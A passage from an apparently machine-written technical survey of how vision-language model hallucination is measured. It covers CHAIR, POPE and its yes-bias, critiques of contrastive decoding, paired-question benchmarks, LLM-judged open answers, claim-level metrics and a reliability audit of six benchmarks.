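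Low CHAIR scores can also come from training that directly targets COCO's object list, as Ben-Kish and colleagues note several earlier methods did. Even at equal coverage, CHAIR doesn't detect errors in color, count, position or action. For the photograph of the fridge, COCO's 80 types include refrigerator, carrot, bottle and orange, but not milk, yogurt, strawberry or blueberry, so LLaVA's strawberry yogurt would not count as an error. The invented orange juice would count only if the program matched the word "bottle" or counted "orange" as the fruit.

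## POPE: yes-or-no questions about what is in the picture

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how researchers ask for the caption. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave LLaVA two prompts for COCO images. An invented object appeared in 32.7% of its captions when the prompt was "Generate a short caption of the image," and in 62.7% when it was "Provide a brief description of the given image." The prompts ask for much the same thing, but the second produced longer captions, at 91 words against 64. CHAIR's word-matching rules were also a problem, because nobody had adapted them to the way newer models write.

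Li and colleagues therefore stopped parsing captions and asked about one object at a time, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test is called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). A program only has to find "yes" or "no" in the answer, and caption length no longer affects the score.

### Choosing objects that are not there

POPE uses 500 COCO images, each with more than three labeled objects. Each image has six questions, three about objects that are in it and three about objects that are not. The answer key comes from COCO's labels, so it includes their mistakes.

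Li and colleagues made three versions of the test, each with a different way of choosing the absent objects. The random version uses randomly chosen COCO objects that are not in the image. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most common across the whole collection. The adversarial version uses the absent objects that most often appear alongside the pictured objects in other images. For a photograph of a table with a plate and a knife but no fork, the random version might include a question about a zebra, the popular one about a car and the adversarial one about a fork.

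The question about the fork is the hardest because models tend to invent objects that usually appear with what is in the picture. In captions from four models, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO. For images with a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. A model that relies on such associations will answer yes about the fork regardless of what the image shows.

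A later version of POPE adds images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

### What the scores measure

Write $h$ for the share of present objects to which the model says yes, and $f$ for the share of absent objects to which it says yes. A yes about an absent object is a hallucination, so $f$ is the hallucination rate. Papers rarely report $f$ itself. They usually report some of these five numbers:

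- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct.
- Recall is the share of present objects to which it says yes, which is $h$.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Li and colleagues use it as the main score.
- The yes-rate is the share of all questions to which the model says yes.

Half of the questions are about present objects, so

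$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + 1 - f}{2} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{h}{h+f} \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2h}{1+h+f} \qquad \text{yes-rate} = \frac{h+f}{2}$$

The hallucination rate $f$ equals the yes-rate minus the accuracy, plus one half, so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports both. The last column below shows $f$ calculated this way for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested.

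| Absent objects | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 55.2% | 93.9% | 16.5% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 62.6% | 93.9% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 69.0% | 93.3% | 44.6% |

InstructBLIP recognized objects that were in the picture about equally well in all three versions. Nearly all of its drop in accuracy came from answering yes about absent objects, which it did almost three times as often in the adversarial version as in the random one.

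A model that always answers yes has $h = f = 1$, which gives it an accuracy of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%. One of the five models, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every question on the popular and adversarial versions. LLaVA came close, with yes-rates of 95% to 99% and F1 scores of 67% to 69%.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a yes-rate, because a model that always says yes can outscore a better one. Always saying yes gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67%. A cautious model that says yes to half of the present objects and 10% of the absent ones answers 70% of the questions correctly, but its F1 is only 62.5%. A model that always says no never hallucinates and also has 50% accuracy, but its F1 is zero.

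LLaVA's tendency to say yes to nearly everything also weakens one of the arguments for POPE, that rewording the question barely changes the results. Li and colleagues reported that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across four wordings, compared with 3.2 points for its mention-level CHAIR rate across four caption prompts. But a model that nearly always says yes will have an F1 of about 67% however the question is worded.

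In another, more convincing check, they compared the yes-or-no answers of two less biased models with the same models' captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP also answered yes for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. So a no on POPE is a good sign that the model won't mention the object in a caption, but a yes is less informative because a model may answer yes for an object it never mentions.

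### Raising the score by saying yes more often

If a model answers yes too rarely, anything that makes it answer yes more often can raise its accuracy, even if the change has nothing to do with the image. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that this explains much of the apparent success of contrastive decoding, a family of methods that change how a model chooses its words without retraining it.

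The best-known of these methods, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice for each word, once with the image and once with a copy obscured by noise. It then combines the two sets of scores:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{image}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{noisy}}$$

Here $z$ is the score of a possible next word and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that a model given a noisy image relies on patterns learned from text, so subtracting the scores it produces from that image should remove the influence of those patterns.

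Yin and colleagues found that the noisy image mostly made LLaVA-1.5 answer no. On the random version of POPE with COCO images, its share of yes answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. Subtracting scores that lean toward no pushes the final answer toward yes. For example, suppose "yes" scores 0.5 points below "no" with the clear image and 2 points below it with the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, "yes" ends up $2 \times (-0.5) - (-2) = 1$ point above "no", so the answer changes to yes whether or not the object is there.

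Yin and colleagues reported accuracy and yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5 with and without VCD. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
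| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO images, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but it also made LLaVA-1.5 answer yes nearly four times as often when asked about absent objects. Accuracy rose only because the model correctly answered yes for more of the objects that were present. On GQA, where LLaVA-1.5 answered yes too often even without VCD, VCD lowered accuracy.

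To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues tried two changes that could not reduce hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other switched the answer to yes whenever yes and no were nearly tied. On the random COCO version, the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 87.6% and the switch raised it to 89.6%, more than VCD did. For the larger 13-billion-parameter model, both changes beat VCD.

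They found a second source of misleading gains. Many papers compare contrastive decoding with a model that picks its words partly at random. When asked whether an image contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so random picking would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards any word much less likely than the top one. A common cutoff is a tenth of the top probability, which is 9.1% here, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always answers this question correctly.

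This rule doesn't use the noisy image. On the adversarial GQA questions, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3% by itself, nearly matching full VCD's 76.4%. On the random ones, it accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain. The rule therefore explains much of VCD's gain, but the result on random questions doesn't support Yin and colleagues' claim that it explains nearly all of it.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the critique by examining individual corrections. A method that detects hallucinations should push wrong "yes" answers toward "no" more strongly than right ones. In random pairs of one wrong and one right "yes" answer from LLaVA-1.5, VCD did this 52% of the time, about as often as chance. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further toward "yes".

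They then replaced the correction with a single constant, the same for all 9,000 questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% for the unmodified model to 86.9%, higher than all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant by its accuracy on POPE itself, which gives it an advantage, but the result still shows that a correction can raise accuracy this much without using any information about the images.

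The gains also don't carry over to captions. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 82.3%, but the share of its captions with an invented object, measured by CHAIR, also rose, from 47.6% to 55.0%.

The evidence against contrastive decoding covers three methods, and the detailed analysis of corrections covers only one model. A newer version, in *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), contrasts the model's final output with that of one of its earlier layers rather than using a noisy image, so the critique may not apply to it. Preference training can also change how readily a model says yes, so POPE scores after RLHF or DPO need the same check.

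### Paired questions

A benchmark can keep a yes-bias from raising scores by asking the same question about two images with opposite correct answers. If it gives credit only when the model gets both right, a model that always says yes scores zero.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *HallusionBench* on this principle, with 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images. They took 165 images from the internet and edited them to make the other 181, often so that the correct answer changed. One question asks whether two orange circles are the same size. Others, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, have a well-known answer that an edited map can contradict. Some of these are also asked without an image, in which case "uncertain" is an accepted answer.

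HallusionBench reports three kinds of accuracy. The first scores each question separately. The second gives credit for an image only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so a model that says one line is both longer and shorter than another gets no credit. The third gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V, the best of the 15 models that Guan and colleagues tested, scored 31.4% on this third measure, and none of the others reached 16%. Random guessing would get both answers right for 25% of two-image pairs.

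Guan and colleagues also measure bias toward yes or no directly. They subtract the share of questions whose correct answer is yes from the share the model answers yes, and they report the fraction of its wrong answers that were yes. For an unbiased model, the difference would be near zero and the fraction would be about half.

Paired scoring still shows differences between newer methods. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on MMVP, which tests fine visual detail with paired images. These are three of its results, along with the share of answers that mention an invented object on a captioning test.

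| Method | MMVP, single questions | MMVP, both in the pair | Answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 63.0% | 34.0% | 44.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 57.3% | 24.7% | 8.3% |
| MED | 79.0% | 60.0% | 9.0% |

RLAIF-V got both images right in 25% of pairs, below the 33% ($0.573^2$) expected if its errors on the two images were independent. A model falls below the independent rate when it tends to give both images the same answer, which is right for only one of them.

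RLAIF-V, which uses preference training, invented far fewer objects in its descriptions than VCD but did worse on MMVP. The methods may not share a starting model, so training may not be the cause. But the results show that a model can invent few objects and still perceive detail poorly. MED, which trains a model on pairs of slightly different images, did well on both tests.

### Plausible falsehoods and strange images

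The test by Mousi and colleagues, which includes the khanjar dagger, applies a similar rule to the one true and two false statements about each of its 9,990 images. If $A_{\text{true}}$ is the share of true statements that a model accepts, and $A_{\text{all}}$ the share of images for which it judges all three statements correctly, the hallucination rate is

$$\frac{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{all}}}{A_{\text{true}}}$$

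AIN, an Arabic-focused model, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialectal Arabic, but its hallucination rate was 79%, so it judged all three statements correctly for only about 20% of the images. Asking models to reason before answering generally raised the hallucination rate, while asking them to answer first and justify the answer afterward lowered it. Two human annotators agreed only about 77% of the time on whether a statement matched its image, so some of the errors may be debatable.

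*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pictures, made with image generators, that defy common sense, such as a chicken with six wings or a hand with six fingers. Each is paired with an ordinary picture that is otherwise as similar as possible. The model is asked the same yes-or-no question about both, such as whether the chicken has two wings and not six.

Across eight models, accuracy averaged 75% on the strange images, 16 points lower than on the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 93.3% to 63.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the strange images (90.3%) than on the ordinary ones (87.7%), but Chen and colleagues warn that this may reflect a tendency to answer "no". The questions describe the ordinary version, so "no" is the correct answer for the strange image, and a model that answers "no" more often will score higher on the strange images and lower on the ordinary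 ones. Averaging the two scores largely cancels this effect, and Gemini still leads GPT-5.4, 89.0% to 78.5%.

On a multiple-choice version, which has no yes-or-no answers, Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.0% on ordinary images to 81.7% on strange ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 94.7% to 58.9%. When GPT-5.4 was wrong about a strange image, it chose the ordinary answer 73% of the time, compared with 33% if it had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

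### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models from late 2026. This Google test has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, and 316 of them include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that may change the names, layout or colors.

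The researchers made the test hard for models by keeping only questions that at least one of five to seven models had gotten wrong. They also kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original question, to ensure that people could answer the questions. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. Their strictest score estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. A single error among the 24 answers to a family cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3, because four answers picked at random from the six to the question with the error have a 1/3 chance of all being correct.

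| Model | One try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 86% when they have to be right every time. If errors were spread evenly and at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

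Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people give the same answer every time.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The two largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the errors, and people only spot-checked its work. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the perception share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image.

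Extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on math and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

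POPE would miss most of these errors because its questions cover only whether an object is present. A model can answer them correctly and still miscount the mugs or misread an arrow's direction.

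## MMHal-Bench: open answers graded by a language model

A program can grade yes-or-no answers, but many questions people ask about images are open-ended. Sun and colleagues also found that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes contradict its detailed description of the same image. In 2023 they built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, twelve in each of eight types. Six types cover object attributes, comparisons between objects, counts, positions, surroundings (such as indoors or outdoors) and full descriptions of the image. The seventh covers things that are not in the image, and the eighth is a mixed group that includes reading text. The photographs come from the validation and test portions of the public OpenImages collection. The questions are new, so a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

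Sun and colleagues designed the questions to make the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so the test is unusually hard for that model. The model averaged 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 1.55.

### The scale and what it rewards

The public version of GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so it graded the answers without the photographs. Its input was the question, the model's answer, a list of labels for things in the image and an answer written by a person. It gave each answer one of seven ratings.

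| | No hallucination | With hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | 6 | – |
| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

One item pairs an image of a slice of toast with the question "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?" The toast has no jam, so the question has a false premise, like the one about the rider of the parked motorcycle. LLaVA answered that the jam was strawberry, which can score at most 2.

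Another possible answer, "There is no jam, only a slice of toast", would probably earn a 5. "I can't tell from this image" would earn a 3. "There is no jam on the toast, which is lying on a blue plate" would earn no more than a 2 if there is no such plate in the image. The scale therefore ranks an answer that avoids the question above one that correctly says there is no jam but gets another detail wrong.

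Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and they recommend also using a test of general helpfulness. If the judge applied the scoring scale as written, a model that answered "I can't tell" to all 96 questions would average 3.0, with no hallucinations. The highest average among the eleven models in their paper was 2.53.

The instructions to the judge also include worked examples. One uses the photograph with the "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan, and its sample answer says that the airport's specific location "cannot be determined from the image". The instructions class this answer as free of hallucination because a model may express uncertainty or fail to answer directly. But they also tell the judge to encourage detailed analysis. They give as a good example a long answer about a smokestack that lists pollutants nobody could see in a photograph, because the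 list follows from the smoke.

### Can a judge grade answers about an image it has not seen?

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer from LLaVA-13B or IDEFICS-80B contained a hallucination. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of LLaVA-13B's answers and 61% of IDEFICS-80B's, so a judge that always reported a hallucination would have been right only about 72% of the time.

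When Yu and colleagues used the test for *RLHF-V*, however, they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because the written information about each image was incomplete. They kept GPT-4's ratings of informativeness but had people look for the hallucinations.

Both findings could be right. LLaVA's answer about the jam contradicts the human answer, and a judge can detect that from the text. But if neither the labels nor the human answer mentions a plate, the judge cannot check a claim about a blue plate. More detailed answers contain more claims that the judge cannot check, so the 94% agreement on two early models may not hold for later ones.

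Judging by the published rates, GPT-4 may undercount hallucinations for some models and overcount them for others. It found hallucinations in 58% of InstructBLIP's answers, while Yu and colleagues' annotators found them in 64%. For LLaVA, GPT-4 found them in 76% or 84% of answers, depending on the size of the model, and the annotators found them in 71%. The two teams may have run the models differently, which could explain part of these differences. Chance also matters, because a rate near 60% on 96 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

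### Checking one claim at a time

A single rating for a whole answer does not show which part is wrong. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, split the answer up first. ChatGPT divides it into short stretches of text and sets aside those that analyze or comment instead of describing the image. It then breaks the rest into single facts about an object, a color, a count, a relation or something else. Finally, a vision-language model checks each fact $e_i$ against the image $I$ and outputs 1 if the image supports it and 0 if not. The score for an answer with $n$ facts is the share supported:

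$$\text{FaithScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I)$$

This method needs no human-written reference answer, so an incomplete reference can't distort the score. The score depends instead on how accurately the checker judges each fact. The best checker that Jing and colleagues tried was LLaVA-1.5, which agreed with human annotators on 85% of facts. If it erred equally often on true and false facts, a perfectly accurate answer would score about 85%. With LLaVA-1.5 as the checker, its own answers scored 86%, the highest of the six models tested. At that level, the score can hardly distinguish a good model from a perfect one, and a model that checks its own answers may repeat its mistakes.

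FaithScore's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR and 0.20 for SPICE. This comparison is somewhat biased toward FaithScore because the human ratings were constructed in much the same way as the metric. Annotators marked individual facts, starting from a list written by ChatGPT, and a formula converted the share of false facts into a rating from 1 to 5.

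Jing and colleagues acknowledge that FaithScore measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that are true, so, like CHAIR, it doesn't penalize a model for saying less. They suggest reporting average answer length alongside it.

### Precision and coverage together

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, combine the two measures in a metric for detailed captions called DCScore. Human experts break a detailed reference caption into a set of claims $O$, and a language model does the same for the model's caption, giving a set $P$. GPT-4o then looks at the image and answers yes or no for each claim in $P$. Write $T$ for the claims it accepts, $Q$ for the claims in $P$ that match the reference, and $E$ for accepted claims that the reference lacks. Then

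$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T|}{|P|} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|Q| + |E|}{|O| + |E|}$$

A correct detail that the human caption left out raises coverage instead of counting as an error.

Suppose the reference caption for the fridge photograph contains ten claims. The plain list contains six, all true and all in the reference: that there are strawberries, carrots, milk, blueberries and yogurts, and that there are three yogurts. The breakfast answer contains five claims about the contents, and two are false: the orange juice and the strawberry flavor. The table adds a one-item answer and a long answer with twelve claims, two of them false and two true but missing from the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

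| Answer | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fridge contains strawberries" | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Plain list | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Breakfast answer | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Long answer | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The first two answers have the same precision, and both score higher on it than the long one. The long answer has the highest F1 despite its two invented items. Whether that is the right order depends on how the description is used. Someone who relies on it because they can't see the fridge might prefer the plain list, so precision and recall are more informative when reported separately than when combined into F1.

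The breakfast answer also describes the fridge as well stocked and its contents as right for a healthy breakfast. Metrics differ in how they treat such remarks. FaithScore leaves them out. DCScore averages two F1 scores, one that includes them and one that doesn't. The judge in *BalCapRL* (2026) accepts a claim only if it is true and a person could point to the thing in the image, so "healthy" would probably count against the answer. A model that learned to drop such remarks would gain precision under the *BalCapRL* rule even if it recognized image content no more accurately.

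On 500 captions, DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the next best metric and 0.19 for FaithScore. FaithScore did much better in its own test, but the human ratings there covered only faithfulness, and people rating a whole caption probably also reward detail. The paper gives the number of annotators as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

Ye and colleagues also built preference data from claim-by-claim checks and added the number of claims to the signal to avoid favoring overly short answers.

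### Judges that see the image

In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) give the judge, GPT-4o, both the image and a human caption. GPT-4o splits a model's caption into claims and marks each true or false, and the factuality score is the share marked true. To measure coverage, they wrote 19,899 multiple-choice questions about 400 images, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. A language model then tries to answer the questions from the caption alone, so it can't answer one about what is on the left side of the table if the caption never mentions it.

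| Model | Factuality | Coverage | F1 on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 44.4 | 30.3 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.3 | 30.5 | 86.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 67.6 | 46.0 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4V | 78.6 | 52.6 | 81.8 |
| Idefics2-8B | 85.2 | 13.4 | 86.2 |

Idefics2 has the highest factuality score and by far the lowest coverage, because its captions are short. GPT-4V's captions are nearly as accurate and support about four times as many correct answers as Idefics2's. POPE scores reflect almost none of these differences. GPT-4V scores lowest on POPE, while InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 score about the same, although their factuality scores differ by up to 41 points.

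Giving the judge the image as well as a reference helped only slightly. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with people's choices of the more factual of two captions, compared with 0.68 for a metric that uses only the reference and 0.63 for FaithScore, which uses only the image.

Lee and colleagues also ran the judge on captions written by people, which should score close to 100. These captions averaged 62.8, which Lee and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. Adding a sentence about an invented object lowered the average to 52.3, and changing relations (a feather below a cat instead of above it) lowered it to 51.9. Changing attributes, such as turning a wooden floor into a metal one, lowered it only to 60.9. So in late 2024 the judge scored accurate captions highest on average but deducted little for wrong colors and materials.

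*ClaimDiff-RL* handles the incomplete reference differently. Its judge lists the differences between a model's caption and a human one, then checks each against the image. An extra claim counts as a hallucination only if the image shows it to be false. Claims that the judge can't confirm or refute are left out, which makes the estimate deliberately low. Facts missing from the model's caption are counted separately.

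Keeping the totals separate prevents omissions from being counted as hallucinations, an easy mistake to make with ready-made scores. In CAPability, a captioning test, a judge checks whether a caption mentions a particular target, such as a stain or an arch. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that a "no" there means an omission. If it were counted as a hallucination, wordy models would appear to hallucinate less simply because they mention more.

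### Newer questions and errors written by people

MMHal-Bench's questions target one model from 2023. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReactBench* that such early tests are now largely too easy for leading models, and they apply the idea of the missing jam on a much larger scale. They edited photographs to remove an expected object or change a familiar attribute, producing images such as a skateboard without wheels and a squirrel with quills. One question asks whether there are wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard, and the correct answer is neither. In other tasks, the model must spot changes between two images or count crowded objects. The benchmark has about 50,000 questions on 4,678 images, in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and short-answer form, and short answers make up half of the score.

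Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model, scored 65.3 out of 100, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 59.5. Asking models to reason step by step usually helped with altered attributes but hurt counting, where Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 46.6%. The test treats every wrong answer as a hallucination, so a miscount of 18 cranes is scored the same as an invented set of wheels.

Test sets for the judges can also go out of date, because they usually consist of errors made by particular models. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) had people write false answers on purpose. Its dataset, SHEEP, has 1,600 human-written samples (400 originals and their corrected machine translations) and 18,400 answers from five models, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators per sample marked the exact words that were wrong and labeled them as inventions,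 misdescriptions, misread text or miscounts.

Annotators agreed more often about the human-written errors than about the models' own, which Mickus and colleagues take as a sign of quality. But the writers had to produce one intended type of error per sample, and deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so a detector could do better on these samples than on real answers. The human-written samples are still useful because a random sample of model answers contains few errors of the rarer types. When a vision-language model picked the samples instead, it flagged misread text and miscounts much less often than other errors.

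### Questions that need knowledge as well as sight

Some benchmarks include questions that can't be answered from the image alone. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,025 such questions in Chinese and English, with short answers that a language model can easily compare with a reference. One question is what year the person in the image was born. A wrong answer concerns faithfulness to the image only if the model failed to recognize the person, not if it just didn't know the date, so the benchmark also includes the simpler question of who the person is.

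In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.5% and GPT-4o 47.2%. GPT-4o answered 45.0% incorrectly and declined the remaining 7.8%. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also scores visual recognition and factual knowledge separately. GPT-4o answered a little over 60% of its questions correctly, but only a little over 30% of a harder subset.

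Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) object in *WorldVQA* that SimpleVQA still mixes recognition with other skills, such as recalling when a company was founded. Their 3,500 questions ask only for the specific name of what the image shows, so "dog" is wrong for a photograph of a Bichon Frise. The benchmark is a poor measure of hallucination by itself, because "dog" is vague but true. Short names are easy to grade, however, and the judge, a text model, agreed with people on 157 of 160 answers.

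| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | 29.3% |

These results date from January 2026, and all five models now have successors. The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting the correct and declined answers. GPT-5.2 has higher accuracy than GPT-5.1 because it attempted more questions, but it also gave more wrong answers. The two models are almost equally reliable when they answer.

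The scores are low partly because Zhou and colleagues removed every question that five leading models all got right, along with some of the other easy ones. The top two places also warrant some caution because Gemini 3 Pro helped check the questions, and Moonshot AI, which built the benchmark, makes Kimi.

Models' stated confidence rarely shows when they are guessing. Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* found that most models reported confidence of 90% to 100% on most questions. Even for Kimi K2.5, the best-calibrated model, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by 37.9 points on average.

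Questions about recent events are harder still. *Worldwide LiveVQA* draws its questions from news, videos and academic sites from August to December 2025, and models without web search did little better than chance. With search, accuracy in English was nearly double that in other languages. These failures may only reflect missing knowledge, so they are weak evidence of hallucination unless the test also records whether the model guessed or declined.

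## An audit of six hallucination benchmarks

In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested six hallucination benchmarks the way psychologists test questionnaires. The six were POPE, OpenCHAIR, MMHal-Bench, GAVIE, and AMBER's captioning test and yes-or-no questions, which they counted separately. GAVIE (2023) works much like MMHal-Bench. It consists of open questions about images, and a language model scores how bad the hallucinations in each answer are.

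The audit ran each benchmark on 20 versions of nine open models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. GPT-4o graded the responses for benchmarks that needed a language model as a grader.

### Four measures

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Yan and colleagues used two measures of reliability and two of validity.

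- Repeatability: they ran the benchmark twice with different random seeds and compared the models' scores.
- Agreement between reworded versions: they rewrote the prompts and compared the scores again. Captioning prompts and open questions got synonyms. Yes-or-no questions got a negation that reverses the correct answer, so "Is there a fork?" would become something like "Is there no fork?"
- Share of valid items: people checked a random sample for wrong or unclear questions and reference answers.
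- Agreement with human judgment: people marked which of the models' answers contradicted the image, and the researchers compared the results with the automatic scores.

Except for the share of valid items, each measure is a correlation across models:

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(S, S')}{\sigma_S\, \sigma_{S'}}$$

$S$ stands for the models' original scores, $S'$ for their scores from the second run, the reworded version or human judges, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change $r$, so $r$ would still be 1 if rewording lowered every model's score by 20 points.

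| Benchmark | Repeatability | Reworded version | Valid items | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 0.999 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.99 | 0.55 | 76% | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | 0.91 | 0.91 | 88% | 0.79 |

POPE gives nearly identical scores when rerun, and those scores agree closely with human judgment, but they only weakly predict how the same models do on negated questions. MMHal-Bench scores change much less when questions are reworded, but they agree less closely with human judgment.

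With only 20 models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for POPE's 0.36 runs from about −0.10 to 0.69, and the interval for MMHal-Bench's 0.88 runs from 0.72 to 0.95. The difference between these two benchmarks is probably real, but the gap between OpenCHAIR (0.68) and GAVIE (0.79) in correlation with human judgment could easily be due to chance.

POPE's scores agree with human judgments at 0.96 but with scores from its own negated version at only 0.36. These figures can differ because the human judges looked at answers to the original questions. If a model answers no to every question and the photograph has no fork, both the program and the human judge mark its answer about the fork correct. The 0.96 therefore shows that the program scores answers properly, but not whether the model checked the photograph for a fork. High repeatability doesn't show this either, since a model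 that always answers no gives the same answers every time.

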